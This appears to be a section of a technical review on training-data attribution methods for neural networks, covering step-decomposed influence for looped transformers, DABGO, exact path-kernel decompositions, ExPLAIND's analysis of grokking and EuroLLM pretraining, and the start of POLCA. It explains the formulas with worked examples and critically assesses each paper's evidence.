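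### Splitting the score over the iterations of a loop

A looped transformer passes its internal state through the same block of layers many times, which lets it compute for longer without extra parameters. TracIn gives one score for all the iterations together. *Step-resolved data attribution for looped transformers* (Kaissis, Mildenberger and colleagues, 2026) introduces Step-Decomposed Influence (SDI), which gives a separate score for each iteration.

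The split relies on how a network computes gradients. Because every iteration uses the same parameters, the query gradient for those parameters is a sum of one part per iteration, φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ_τ, where τ is the number of iterations. The score for iteration t is

Iₜ(z, z′) = Σᵢ ηᵢ ⟨∇ℓ(θᵢ, z), φₜ(θᵢ, z′)⟩

and the scores for all iterations add up exactly to the TracInCP score for the looped block. A training example that scores +0.5 in the early iterations and −0.4 in the late ones has a total of only 0.1, which would make it look unimportant. The same approach can split the training gradient instead, or both gradients at once.

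To save memory, Kaissis and colleagues compress the gradients while the network is still computing them. In a test with a 135-million-parameter model and 32 iterations, this allowed batches ten times larger on one GPU. The compressed scores differed from the exact ones by about 4%, and the TracIn totals by about 2%.

Their most convincing result is on a small transformer that they trained to tell whether a string of bits contains an odd or even number of ones. On the input 0101…, the influence scores rose and fell with a period of four iterations. This led them to examine the model's internal state, and they found that it cycled through four clusters. They then replaced the model's output layer with a table that looked up the answer from the nearest cluster. The table gave the right answer on every new alternating input and on about 93% of ordinary 40-bit test strings. The evidence for the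 cycle therefore comes from the internal states and the table rather than the influence scores.

The results on Sudoku are harder to interpret. Training puzzles with at least 45 blanks had a median self-influence of 0.451, compared with 0.225 for those with at most 42. Self-influence also had a rank correlation of 0.919 with a puzzle's total influence on the test puzzles, regardless of sign. Kaissis and colleagues conclude that the most memorised puzzles are also the most broadly influential. But both measures grow with the length of the training gradient, so large gradients alone could produce much of this correlation. They also report that hard training puzzles act later in the loop, but the difference is small. The second half of the iterations accounts for 25.3% of their influence on hard test puzzles, compared with 24.3% for easy training puzzles.

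In a 328-million-parameter chat model, the influence of maths problems grew almost exponentially from one iteration to the next, and the last iteration usually accounted for at least half of the total, however many iterations the model ran. Kaissis and colleagues suggest that the model keeps an internal count of its iterations. A simpler possibility is that the gradient shrinks by a similar factor each time it passes back through the block, which would produce the same curve without a counter.

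### Moving the model along the query gradient

TracIn needs a gradient for every training example. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, avoid this by reversing the roles of the two examples. Their method, DABGO, takes a text that the model has generated and trains the finished model on it for ten steps. Starting again from the finished model, it then takes ten steps in the opposite direction, which make the text less likely. This gives two altered models, θ₋ with a lower loss on the text and θ₊ with a higher one. The score of a training example z is the difference between its losses under the two:

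|ℓ(θ₋, z) − ℓ(θ₊, z)|

To first order, this is another inner product of a training gradient and a query gradient. If the two models lie at θ − d and θ + d, with d pointing along the query gradient, their losses on z differ by about 2⟨g, d⟩, where g is the gradient of the loss on z. Before each step, DABGO also divides the gradient by a measure of how sensitive the model's predictions on the training data are to each parameter. This preconditioner reduces damage to what the model has already learned.

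Using both directions cancels the second-order effect of curvature, because that effect is the same at θ + d and θ − d and drops out of the difference. The cancellation is only partial after ten steps, since the two paths are no longer mirror images, but it may help explain why the combination works better than either direction alone. Berdoz and colleagues themselves suggest that the two directions pick up complementary signals.

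They trained two small GPT-2-style models, one on 230 million tokens of Wikipedia abstracts and one on 2 million tokens of books from Project Gutenberg. (A token is a word or part of a word.) To compare attribution methods, they took each method's highest-ranked training examples, trained the model on them for one step, and measured how much the probability of the generated text rose or fell. The competing methods were BM25, which matches keywords; Gecko, which compares numerical summaries of the texts; and TrackStar, which compares gradients. The table gives the average percentage change for the top example and the top 20.

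| Method | Wikipedia, top 1 | Wikipedia, top 20 | Gutenberg, top 1 | Gutenberg, top 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random examples | 1.6 | 8.9 | 42.9 | 42.8 |
| BM25 | 159.1 | 68.3 | 75.7 | 104.4 |
| TrackStar | 3.9 | 10.3 | 61.7 | 60.6 |
| Gecko | 43.5 | 14.5 | 127.5 | 258.5 |
| DABGO | 133.8 | 76.7 | 98.3 | 470.7 |

DABGO has the best results with the top 20 examples on both datasets, but on Wikipedia it is only slightly better than a keyword search. With the top three Wikipedia examples, DABGO scored 101.2, compared with 83.4 for the steps that make the text less likely and 22.5 for the steps that make it more likely.

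The measure suits DABGO because a single training step on an example changes the probability of the generated text through an inner product at the final parameters, which is close to what DABGO estimates. The measure does not establish what effect the example had during the original training, although a small retraining test on four texts also favoured DABGO. Both the score and the measure ignore the sign, so proponents and opponents count alike. Some of the texts must have become more likely in the results above 100%, since a probability cannot fall by more than 100%.

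DABGO also needs two passes over the whole training set for every generated text, whereas TracIn can compute shortened training gradients once, store them, and reuse them for any number of test examples.

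## Exact path kernels and ExPLAIND: rebuilding a prediction from its training steps

TracIn's scores add up only roughly to the change in loss they explain. Another group of methods takes the model's output as the query and tries to split it into parts that add up to the whole prediction. These methods grew out of a result about kernel machines, an older type of model that predicts by comparing a new input with stored training examples.

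A kernel machine computes

f(x) = b + a₁K(x, x₁) + a₂K(x, x₂) + …

The kernel K measures how similar the new input x is to a training input, aₖ is the weight of training example k, and b is a constant. Suppose b is 0 and two training examples have weights 2 and −1. If a new input has a similarity of 0.9 to the first and 0.3 to the second, the prediction is 2 × 0.9 − 1 × 0.3 = 1.5. Each training example has its own term, which shows how much it contributed to the prediction. A neural network keeps only its parameters, which aren't labelled with the training examples that shaped them.

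### Networks as approximate kernel machines

*Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine* (Domingos, 2020) showed that a network's prediction can still take a similar form. The proof uses infinitely small training steps, for which the first-order rule is exact.

Let the query be the network's output on x, and write q(x) for its prediction gradient. The loss gradient on training example k is a product of two factors. One is ℓ′ₖ, the slope of the loss with respect to the network's output on that example, which for the squared loss ½(f − y)² is simply the prediction minus the target. The other is q(xₖ), the prediction gradient for that example's input. Since gradient descent moves the parameters against the sum of these loss gradients, the output on x changes at the rate

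df(x)/dt = −Σₖ ℓ′ₖ ⟨q(x), q(xₖ)⟩

The inner product ⟨q(x), q(xₖ)⟩ measures the similarity between x and xₖ, and is large and positive when the same parameter changes would raise both outputs. Domingos calls this inner product the tangent kernel, and its total over training the path kernel. The final output is the starting output plus a weighted sum of path kernels, one for each training example. Example k's weight aₖ is the average of −ℓ′ₖ over training, weighted by the tangent kernel.

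Inputs that look different can be similar in this sense. For instance, the peaks of a sine wave can be arbitrarily far apart as inputs but have similar gradients.

There are good reasons to be more cautious than Domingos was in interpreting the theorem. He described a network's parameters as a superposition of its training examples, and doubted the common view that deep learning discovers new representations of its data.

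As Domingos remarks, both aₖ and b depend on the new input x, unlike in an ordinary kernel machine. Courtois, Morel and Arias (2022), in *Can neural networks extrapolate?*, find such weights hard to interpret. Domingos's proof obtains them by multiplying and dividing by the path kernel, which can make a weight larger than −ℓ′ₖ ever was during training. Suppose an example's tangent kernel with x is 1 in the first half of training and −0.9 in the second, while −ℓ′ₖ is 1 in the first half and 0.5 in the second. If each half lasts one unit of time, the example contributes 1 − 0.45 = 0.55 to the output. The path kernel is 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, so the weight has to be 5.5, although −ℓ′ₖ never exceeded 1.

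Courtois and colleagues prefer to stop the derivation before this division. They point out that the network's rate of change at each moment is exactly a kernel machine.

The path kernel also depends on how the parameters moved, so nobody can compute it until training has finished, whereas most users of kernel machines choose the kernel in advance. If a network learns new representations, they will change its prediction gradients and therefore its path kernel. The theorem is thus compatible with representation learning, although Domingos doubts that it happens.

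The last limitation is the size of the steps. Courtois and colleagues also derived a version of the theorem for steps of ordinary size, with an error on the order of the sum of the squared learning rates. Halving the learning rate and doubling the number of steps would roughly halve this error but not remove it.

### An exact version for steps of any size

Bell and colleagues removed the error by replacing q(x) with its path average over each step, while keeping the training gradients fixed at their values from the start of the step. For plain gradient descent, the change in output at step s is

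fₛ₊₁(x) − fₛ(x) = −η Σₖ ℓ′ₖ ⟨q̄ₛ(x), qₛ(xₖ)⟩

For example, a model with one parameter, f(x) = θ²x, might start at θ = 1 and receive a first update of +0.3, with 0.2 from example A and 0.1 from example B. For the input x = 3, the output rises from 3 to 3 × 1.3² = 5.07, an increase of 2.07. The prediction gradient 2θx grows from 6 to 7.8 during the step, so its average is 6.9. A therefore contributes 6.9 × 0.2 = 1.38 and B contributes 6.9 × 0.1 = 0.69, for a total of 2.07. Using the starting gradient of 6 instead would give contributions of 1.2 and 0.6, leaving 0.27 of the increase unexplained.

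Adding up the steps gives the trained network's output. Bell and colleagues describe the result as an ensemble of kernel machines, one for each step. The ensemble becomes a single kernel machine if two further conditions hold.

The reduction requires the slopes ℓ′ₖ to stay the same throughout training. For a classifier, whether they do depends on whether the final log-softmax, which turns logits into log-probabilities, counts as part of the network or part of the loss. If it is part of the network, the loss is minus the output for the right class, so its slope is always −1. If it is part of the loss, the slopes change during training and the reduction fails, as it also does for the squared error. Each example's loss gradient is the same either way, so for a given query the choice doesn't change how much each example contributes.

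The untrained network must also give the same output for every input, because b is a constant. Bell and colleagues ensured this by setting the last layer's weights to zero before training.

They tested the formula on a small network that sorted points from three clusters. With 100 sample points for the integral in each training step, the formula matched the network's outputs to machine precision. For a convolutional network on MNIST, the match depended heavily on the number of sample points. A single point, which amounts to the older approximate kernel, was not enough, so they used 200.

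The kernel recovered in the cluster experiment was unlike those people usually choose. A training point's kernel value was not proportional to its distance from the test point. In most directions, both kernel values and the confidence of predictions grew with distance from the training data. Training points near the boundary between two classes had slightly more influence than others in their class, probably because the network still misclassified some of them late in training.

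### The ExPLAIND theorem for AdamW

Bell and colleagues worked out their main result for plain gradient descent with a fixed learning rate, and argued that similar results would hold for other first-order optimizers. Eichin and colleagues worked out the result for AdamW, including small batches, changing learning rates and weight decay, and based their method, ExPLAIND, on it.

The derivation starts from the AdamW update at step s:

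Δθₛ = −ηₛ m̂ₛ/(√v̂ₛ + ε) − ηₛλθₛ

The momentum average m̂ₛ mixes the gradients of all batches so far, so the next move is to write it out as a sum. Number the steps from 0, and let gᵢₖ be the loss gradient on example k at step i. Let wᵢₖ be the example's weight in that batch, which is 1/n for a batch of n examples and zero if the example is not in it. Then

m̂ₛ = Σᵢ cₛᵢ Σₖ wᵢₖ gᵢₖ, where cₛᵢ = (1 − β₁) β₁^(s−i) / (1 − β₁^(s+1))

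The first sum runs over all steps i up to s, and β₁ is the factor that shrinks older gradients at each step. The weights cₛᵢ add up to 1 at every step. The first step uses only its own batch. With β₁ = 0.9, the second step gives a weight of about 0.47 to the first batch and 0.53 to the new one.

Example k's part of the update at step s is therefore

uₛₖ = −ηₛ Σᵢ cₛᵢ wᵢₖ gᵢₖ / (√v̂ₛ + ε)

The last move is to take the inner product of every part of the update with the path-averaged gradient q̄ₛ(x) and add up the steps. This gives the theorem:

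f_final(x) = f_start(x) + Σₛ Σₖ ⟨q̄ₛ(x), uₛₖ⟩ − Σₛ ηₛλ ⟨q̄ₛ(x), θₛ⟩

The starting prediction f_start(x) is the untrained network's output for x, so no training example contributes to it. It can vary with x because the theorem adds up changes from that starting point and does not require b to be a constant.

The double sum contains the training examples' contributions, which momentum spreads over many steps. With β₁ = 0.9, a batch's gradient delivers about half of its total weight in the first seven steps. Each later contribution pairs the old training gradient with the q̄ₛ(x) and scaling of the current step. An example can therefore raise an output at the step that uses it and, through momentum, lower the same output ten steps later.

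The final sum is the effect of weight decay, which can be large. Eichin and colleagues trained a small transformer with λ = 4 and a learning rate of 0.001, and at those settings weight decay alone would halve a parameter about every 170 steps. They also prove a version for SGD with momentum, in which weight decay passes through the running total along with the gradients.

The same theorem covers other queries, such as the loss, the difference between two class scores or the activation of an inner layer. In each case, q̄ₛ(x) becomes the path-averaged gradient of that quantity, and the parts of the update stay the same.

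According to the abstract, the theorem turns AdamW models into kernel machines, but the sum is valid whether or not it meets the strict definition of a kernel machine. To meet that definition, it would need constant loss slopes and a constant starting output, as in Bell and colleagues' case, and a single rule for turning both training and test inputs into gradients.

### Scores by parameter, example or step

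Each inner product in the theorem is a sum over parameters, so the smallest unit of ExPLAIND is a score for the effect of one training example, through one parameter at one training step, on one output for one input. Eichin and colleagues collect these scores in a table with an axis for each of these five variables, and define separate scores for weight decay, which are not tied to a training example. They subtract the scores from the starting prediction, so a positive score in their paper means that the output fell. In the numbers below, a positive value means that the output rose.

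With the earlier example of q = (−2, 1) and two training examples that contributed (0.2, −0.1) and (0.1, 0.2) to the update, the table for one step is:

| | Example 1 | Example 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter 1 | −0.4 | −0.2 | −0.6 |
| Parameter 2 | −0.1 | +0.2 | +0.1 |
| Total | −0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |

The row totals give the split by parameter that Loss Change Allocation would produce, and the column totals give a split by training example like TracIn's. The individual entries also show details that both splits lose, such as why example 2 has a total of zero. It lowered the output through one parameter and raised it by the same amount through the other.

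With more steps and parameters, a user can add up the scores for any group, such as all the parameters in a layer or all the training images of one class during the first 100 steps.

A parameter that raises half of the predictions and lowers the other half could have a total near zero. Eichin and colleagues therefore also define an importance score, which adds up the absolute values of the totals for each prediction and each output. Opposite effects on different predictions no longer cancel, but opposite effects of different training examples on the same prediction still do. In the table above, Example 2's importance would be zero too.

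ExPLAIND also compares whole predictions by the cosine similarity between their lists of scores. Two predictions are similar by this measure if the same examples moved them in the same direction through the same parameters.

### Checking the sum

To check the theorem, Eichin and colleagues rebuilt the outputs of three small models from their scores and compared them with the real outputs. The models were a ResNet-9 for telling cats from dogs, a convolutional network for MNIST digits, and a transformer for modular addition, which means adding two numbers and taking the remainder after division by 113. They trained the ResNet using SGD with momentum and the other two using AdamW.

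| Model | Agreement, 10 points | Agreement, 100 points |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9, cats and dogs | 0.997 | 1.0 |
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 0.998 | 1.0 |
| Transformer, modular addition | 0.748 | 1.0 |

Agreement is the share of inputs for which the rebuilt and real outputs give the same answer, and the points are the gradients sampled along each step. With 100 points, the rebuilt probabilities also matched the real ones almost perfectly, with a KL divergence (a measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities) of 0.0 for all three models. With 10 points, the KL divergence was 0.885 for the transformer.

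The transformer's sensitivity may be partly due to its longer training, because errors in the integral can accumulate from step to step. It trained for 1,939 steps, compared with 20 for the digit model and fewer than 500 for the ResNet, judging by their batch sizes.

The theorem guarantees a match if the integral is accurate, so comparing the rebuilt model with the real one tests the numerical method and the code. It does not check whether the individual scores are right. If a bug swapped the contributions of two training examples, the total would stay the same and the rebuilt model would still match the real one.

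### Pruning by score

In a separate experiment, Eichin and colleagues tested the scores for individual parameters. They ranked the MNIST network's parameters by importance, kept the highest-ranked ones and set the rest to zero, except in the output layer. They compared this with a method from Li and colleagues (2017), which removes small weights in stages and retrains the network after each stage.

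With 70% to 99% of parameters removed, the two methods reached comparable test accuracy over five runs, and ExPLAIND did so without retraining. The output probabilities of its pruned networks also stayed closer to the original network's at every level of pruning.

The comparable accuracy is good evidence that the scores pick out parameters that matter, but the closeness to the original is less impressive because retraining optimizes for correct answers, not for preserving the original network's exact probabilities. Comparing ExPLAIND with magnitude pruning without retraining would better show how much information the scores add beyond weight size.

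Pruning also measures something slightly different from the scores. A score measures the effect of a parameter's change during training, while pruning sets the parameter to zero, which also removes its starting value. A parameter that started at 0.5 and barely changed could have a score near zero, even though the rest of the network had come to depend on it.

### Computing cost

The full table of scores is too big to store. For the transformer, a single test input would have nearly 90 trillion scores, one for each combination of 1,939 steps, 4,000 training examples, 115 outputs and, judging by the layer sizes, about 100,000 parameters. A user therefore has to decide which totals to keep before running the method.

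Computing the scores is also slow. With 100 points per step, the transformer needs 193,900 gradients for each output on each test input, in addition to the training gradients. Training the models took less than 5 hours on part of an A100 GPU, while one full ExPLAIND analysis took about 20 hours on a newer H200. Including repeats and debugging, the project used about 240 hours on the H200. The analysis therefore took much more computation than training, although Eichin and colleagues say it is often comparable to a single training run.

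The computation was much smaller for the MNIST model, which had only 20 training steps. Scoring the training examples took 170 seconds, compared with 100 for TracIn and 114 for TRAK, another gradient-based attribution method.

One shortcut for larger models is to add the training gradients together before taking the inner product, if the user doesn't need a score for each training example. The result is the same because the inner product is linear.

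The other shortcut is to leave out some of the training steps, which does lose accuracy. Eichin and colleagues trained the MNIST model for five passes through the data and ranked the steps by how much each one changed the loss on unseen digits. The top 60% of steps were enough to reproduce the model's predictions closely. Skipping steps also means that some of the momentum can't be divided among training examples, because the gradients from the skipped steps are missing.

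### What the exactness covers

The scores add up exactly to the prediction, but a single example's score does not depend on that example alone.

One reason is Adam's scaling. The proof writes out the momentum average m̂ as a sum over training examples but leaves v̂, the average of squared gradients, as it is, which is reasonable, since the square root of a sum does not split into one part per term. But v̂ is in the denominator, so every training example also affects how the others' gradients are scaled. In the earlier case of two examples with gradients of 1 and 3, the first got a quarter of the parameter's movement. If the second gradient had been 7, the parameter would still have moved by −η, but the first example would have got only an eighth, even though its own gradient and the model were the same.

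*In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses the same problem for Shapley values, which define an example's contribution as the average difference it makes when added to every possible subset of the data. For SGD, an earlier method could estimate these values during a single training run, because each example adds a separate part to the update. Adam's scaling breaks this additivity. Ding and colleagues restore it by assuming that the optimizer's state is fixed at each step, much as ExPLAIND treats v̂ as given.

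With this assumption, their estimates had a correlation above 0.99 with measured contributions. Estimates that treated Adam as SGD did much worse, though the paper reports their correlation as both 0.11 and 0.74. Treating the state as fixed seems to work well for the immediate effect of a step. This is not surprising late in training, because v̂ averages over many steps and changes little in any one. In the modular-addition transformer, the newest gradient supplies only about 1% of v̂. But near the start of a run the newest gradients dominate v̂, and an unusually large gradient can reduce the scaling for many steps afterwards, which no example's score includes.

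The path-averaged gradient also makes an example's contribution depend on the other examples in its batch, even under plain gradient descent. In the example with f(x) = θ²x, A contributed 1.38 to the output when B was in the same batch. If A's update of 0.2 had been the only one, the average gradient would have been 6.6 and A would have contributed 1.32. B increased A's contribution by moving θ to values where the output is more sensitive to changes in θ.

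The same thing happens over a whole run. Early examples determine the parameters at which later gradients are computed, but the later examples get all the credit for those gradients. Suppose one early batch teaches a network to recognise edges, and later examples have a large effect only because of this. Removing the early batch would change the rest of training, yet its own score could be small.

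Eichin and colleagues warn that their scores are not causal explanations, and that reading them as such could lead to wrong conclusions or misguided policy. The scores describe the exact influence of the data in one particular run. When used to predict the effect of training on different data, they do only about as well as TracIn's scores.

*On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (Guo, He and Morel, 2026) extends Domingos's formula to SGD, momentum, RMSprop (a relative of Adam) and Adam itself, at ordinary learning rates. The extended formula gives a network's average output over random choices of batches, with an error proportional to the learning rate. It treats Adam's scaling as a preconditioner that changes over time, and it requires smooth activation functions, which excludes the widely used ReLU. Because of the averaging and the error, it is less precise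 than ExPLAIND about any single network, but it doesn't depend on how the data was shuffled in one particular run.

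## ExPLAIND applied to sudden generalisation and to language-model pretraining

An exact sum is useful only if its parts reveal something about how a model learned. Eichin and colleagues looked for patterns in those parts for two training runs, one of their modular-addition transformer and one of a 1.7-billion-parameter language model.

### Grokking and modular addition

The small transformer shows grokking, which Power and colleagues first reported in 2022. A network that groks begins by memorising its training examples while failing on new ones. After much more training on the same examples, it quickly becomes accurate on new ones too.

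In this task, both numbers lie between 0 and 112. For 100 and 20, the sum is 120, and the remainder after division by 113 is 7. A network can memorise its training examples, but it needs a general method for pairs that were not in its training data.

Eichin and colleagues trained on 4,000 pairs and tested on another 2,000. Training accuracy was nearly perfect around step 800, when test accuracy was still close to zero. Test accuracy then reached 100% at step 1,939, when they stopped training.

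*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) had already explained how a similar network solves the task. The network turns each number into angles and adds the angles. For every possible answer c, it computes waves of the form cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), where k is the number of times the wave repeats over 113 numbers. Each wave equals 1 at the right answer but also comes close to 1 at some wrong ones. The network adds five waves, with k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, which all peak together only at the right answer.

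Nanda and colleagues used these waves to follow the method as it developed. They removed the five waves from the logits and calculated the loss on the training data, which shows how well the network does by memorisation alone. They also calculated the loss with only the five waves left in, which shows how well the general method works by itself. Training fell into three phases:

| Phase | Epochs | Training loss without the waves | Loss with only the waves | Test loss |
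|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | Falls | High | High |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Rises | Starts to fall | High |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Levels off | Keeps falling | Drops suddenly |

Much of the general method is therefore in place before test accuracy jumps. Nanda and colleagues think weight decay drives the change, because the general method needs smaller weights than memorisation. The weights shrink sharply during cleanup, and the networks never grokked without weight decay or another form of regularisation. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) reports the same phases for other mathematical operations of this kind, and describes them as partially overlapping.

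Barez and colleagues point out that researchers usually derive such measures from the finished network before applying them to earlier checkpoints. ExPLAIND's layer scores require a detailed record of training, but no knowledge of the method the network ends up using.

### Influence by layer

Eichin and colleagues trained a network in which an embedding turns each number into a list of 64 values. An attention layer combines the two numbers, two linear layers process the result, and a decoder turns it into a score for each answer. At every training step, they measured how much the training examples and weight decay changed the outputs through each layer.

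The effects of the training examples and of weight decay both began to grow when memorisation started, around step 200, and peaked near step 1,700. Both then declined, and weight decay had the larger effect near the end. The two curves are similar partly because of how AdamW works. When a parameter stops moving, the push from the training examples and the shrinkage from weight decay must cancel, so their effects on the output are equal in size. The larger effect of weight decay near the end is more informative and fits the sharp fall in weights during cleanup.

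The decoder had the most influence during memorisation. The influence of the attention and linear layers peaked later, and then the decoder's peaked again. Eichin and colleagues interpret this sequence as the start of circuit formation. The embedding had little influence until then. Afterwards, its influence kept rising slightly until the end of training, while that of every other layer fell.

Weight decay acted mainly through the embedding and the decoder. This comparison uses signed totals, so it indicates the size of an effect less reliably than the importance scores do.

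Eichin and colleagues conclude from these curves that the middle layers first develop a general way of representing the sum, which they call a representation pipeline. They argue that test accuracy then rises quickly because the embedding and decoder align with this pipeline. They present this alignment as a previously unreported final phase of grokking.

### Cyclic patterns in the influence scores

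Eichin and colleagues also split the decoder's influence by training example. They arranged the scores in a grid, with training examples along one axis and test examples along the other, both ordered by their sums. At every stage, some training examples affected all the test examples in a similar way. After memorisation, a repeating pattern also appeared. At first, a training example strongly influenced test examples whose answers differed from its own by a multiple of 2. The distance between repeats then grew steadily.

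These scores add up the effects on all 115 outputs, so a strong score doesn't show whether the training example favoured the right answer over the wrong ones.

A similar pattern appeared in the cosine similarity between test examples' lists of scores. It emerged around steps 450 to 500, before training accuracy was nearly perfect, so the general method seems to have started forming while the network was still memorising. Late in training, the similarity of two test examples in the higher layers roughly followed a single smooth wave that repeated every 113 numbers.

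To check this, ExPLAIND used lasso regression to fit a mixture of waves to the similarities from steps 1,850 to 1,900. Lasso gives a weight of zero to waves that add little. The wave that repeats every 113 numbers had a weight of 0.112, and the next largest weight was 0.008.

Eichin and colleagues regard this as consistent with the waves that Nanda and colleagues found, but the fit is a weak test of that because it included only waves with whole-number periods from 2 to 113. Four of the five waves in the earlier network have periods of 3.2, 2.8, 2.7 and 2.2, and none of the waves in the fit matches these well. If the new network uses the same waves, which it may not, the fit could have missed most of them.

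### Transplanting trained layers

Influence scores alone can't establish that the middle layers cause generalisation, so Eichin and colleagues moved trained layers between networks. They copied the attention layer and first linear layer from a fully trained network into a new one, initialised its other parameters randomly, and trained it. The new network generalised within 200 steps and skipped the usual memorisation phase. Transplanting only the attention layer, which they repeated over five runs, also worked. Layers from earlier checkpoints, such as step 1,539, also led to rapid generalisation, though with slightly lower final accuracy.

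This is good evidence that the slow part of grokking is building the middle layers, and that a new embedding and decoder can quickly adapt to them. It also suggests that most of the useful structure existed 400 steps before the end of the original run.

It is weaker evidence about what happened in those 400 steps. The new network's embedding and decoder were randomly initialised and had nothing to unlearn, whereas those in the original network had already adapted to memorisation. The final phase of the original network's training might have aligned these outer layers with the rest of the network, removed memorised answers from them, or both.

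The size of the transplanted weights may also contribute to the speed-up. Barez and colleagues cite work showing that changing the overall size of a network's starting weights can produce or eliminate grokking. Transplanting the same weights in shuffled order would show how much of the speed-up comes from their size alone.

A second experiment tests the alignment claim more directly. Eichin and colleagues took checkpoints from the original run and replaced their embedding, second linear layer and decoder with those of the finished network. Accuracy improved by over 15%, and the checkpoints made fewer of their systematic cyclic errors. The final outer layers could therefore already use middle layers that were not fully trained.

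The improvement alone is unsurprising, because the finished network gets every test example right and these three layers contain about half of its parameters, judging by their sizes. It is more telling that replacing other combinations of layers made the checkpoints worse.

### Alignment and cleanup

The alignment phase covers much the same part of training as Nanda and colleagues' cleanup phase, although the two timelines can't be matched step by step. Their network took about 10,000 epochs to generalise, with one step per epoch. Eichin and colleagues used four times as much weight decay and trained on a larger share of the possible pairs. Nanda and colleagues found that weaker weight decay delays grokking, and that with enough data the gap between training and test loss disappears.

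The measurements also show signs of alignment. During cleanup, the embedding became much more concentrated on a few waves, and so did the combined effect of the second linear layer and the output matrix, which together act as the decoder. These are the three layers that improved the checkpoints in the replacement experiment.

Alignment and cleanup could therefore be two descriptions of the same change. If weight decay removes the parts of the embedding and decoder that were used for memorisation, the remaining parts will fit the middle layers better.

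Some evidence suggests that the final phase involves more than removal. The loss computed with only the five waves left in, which excludes most of the memorised solution, kept falling during cleanup. The general method was therefore still improving, as the alignment account would predict. But this doesn't show that the improvement came from the outer layers, and the layer-by-layer influence curves describe a single small network. Eichin and colleagues leave open whether the pattern extends to larger models and harder tasks.

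### EuroLLM: one simulated step per checkpoint

The second case study uses EuroLLM-1.7B, a language model with 24 layers. Martins, Fernandes and colleagues (*EuroLLM*, 2024) trained it on 4 trillion tokens, mostly text in 35 languages. Each step used 3,072 sequences of 4,096 tokens, so the run took about 318,000 steps. For the last 10% of training, they lowered the learning rate and switched to higher-quality data.

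Eichin and colleagues had 37 checkpoints from the first training phase. This phase covers about 286,000 steps, so the checkpoints would be about 7,700 steps apart if evenly spaced. They had neither the parameters in between nor the original batches, so they simulated one training step at each checkpoint:

1. They started from the saved parameters and drew a new batch with the same size and mix of languages as the original ones.
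2. They updated the model once on this batch.
3. They measured the change in loss on another batch that the model had not seen, and split that change with ExPLAIND, using 100 points along the update.

The analysis summed the training gradients first to save computation, so its scores show the whole batch's effect through each layer. It took about 15 minutes per checkpoint on one H100 GPU.

The new batches lowered the loss by 6.05 × 10⁻⁴ on average. The scores reproduced these changes with an average error of 4.46 × 10⁻⁸, which is less than 0.01% of the average change.

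### A shift from MLP to attention layers

The scores change around step 60,000. Before then, most of the reduction in loss came through the MLP layers (which process each token separately), first those near the input and then those nearer the output. Afterwards, the lower and middle layers became relatively more important, and the attention layers, which move information between tokens, also began to lower the loss. The embeddings contributed little throughout.

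The effect of weight decay changed at about the same time. It grew quickly until around step 50,000 and more slowly afterwards. Weight decay at first lowered the loss through the output embeddings, which turn the model's final internal state into token scores, but after step 60,000 its effect through them raised the loss.

Eichin and colleagues suggest that the model first builds representations, mostly in its MLP layers, and later learns to combine information from context. The learning-rate schedule is not an obvious alternative explanation, because the warm-up ended at about step 32,000 and the rate then stayed constant. But they did not test their suggestion with an experiment like the layer transplants. If the checkpoints are evenly spaced, only seven or eight come before the shift, so its timing is uncertain by several thousand steps.

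Eichin and colleagues lacked the gradients from the skipped steps, so they could not divide momentum among training examples and instead gave it a single score at each checkpoint. By this score, momentum kept switching between lowering and raising the loss from one checkpoint to the next. They suggest that momentum is one source of the short-term ups and downs in training loss, but the measurements are too far apart to establish this. The effect could reverse every few steps, as individual parameters did in the image networks of Lan and colleagues, or over thousands of steps.

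The scores for each new batch are also incomplete, because momentum would carry the batch's gradient into later steps. If β₁ were 0.9, a common setting, the simulated step would include only a tenth of that gradient's total weight. Eichin and colleagues describe a way to correct for this but did not apply it to EuroLLM.

### What the small error establishes

As with the smaller models, the close match shows only that 100 points were enough to calculate the path-averaged gradient accurately. The match would be just as close for an update that moved the parameters at random, so it is not evidence that the simulated updates were typical of training.

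Eichin and colleagues describe the 37 EuroLLM checkpoints as a subsample of the training steps. But when they tested subsampling on the MNIST model, they kept the 60% of steps that changed the loss most. For EuroLLM, they simulated about one step for every 7,700 real ones, using whichever checkpoints were available.

The simulated changes can't sum to the real loss curve. If each of the 286,000 steps had lowered the loss by 6.05 × 10⁻⁴, the loss would have fallen by about 173. A model that gives equal probability to all 128,000 tokens in EuroLLM's vocabulary has a loss of 11.8, and the loss can't go below zero. Either momentum, weight decay and later batches undo most of the gain from a typical batch, or a few checkpoints with unusually large changes account for most of the average.

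This affects how to interpret the shift at step 60,000. If the MLP layers produce large gains that the next few steps reverse, they would look important in every simulated step while contributing little to lasting progress. The scores show which layers respond most usefully to a new batch at each stage of training, but not which layers account for the fall in loss between successive checkpoints.

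Other work with public checkpoints stays closer to the real run. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) studies the Pythia models, whose checkpoints are mostly 1,000 steps apart, and samples examples from the data each model saw in each interval. *Finite-Size Gradient Transport in Large Language Model Pretraining* (2026) uses the difference between neighbouring checkpoints as the update, so Δθ covers all 1,000 steps.

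Combining the actual parameter differences between EuroLLM's checkpoints with gradients averaged along a straight line between those checkpoints would give layer scores that add up to the actual change in loss. The split between layers would still depend on the choice of a straight line, and the scores would not show what each training example contributed.

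## POLCA: splitting the loss along directions of high curvature

Layers and single parameters are convenient units for attribution, but a network may learn a skill by moving many parameters together. Kangaslahti and colleagues developed Projection-Oriented Loss Change Allocation (POLCA), which instead splits the change in loss along directions in parameter space. POLCA uses the loss on one token as its query and aims to find sudden steps in learning that the overall loss curve hides.

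### How a smooth curve can hide sudden learning

A language model's loss falls smoothly for most of training. The few visible drops attract attention because they often mark when the model acquires a specific ability, such as a piece of grammar. Kangaslahti and colleagues call these events breakthroughs and argue that averaging the loss hides most of them. Suppose the loss on each of 100 tokens drops from 2 to 0 within 100 steps, one token after another. The average loss then falls in a straight line over 10,000 steps, and no single drop is visible.

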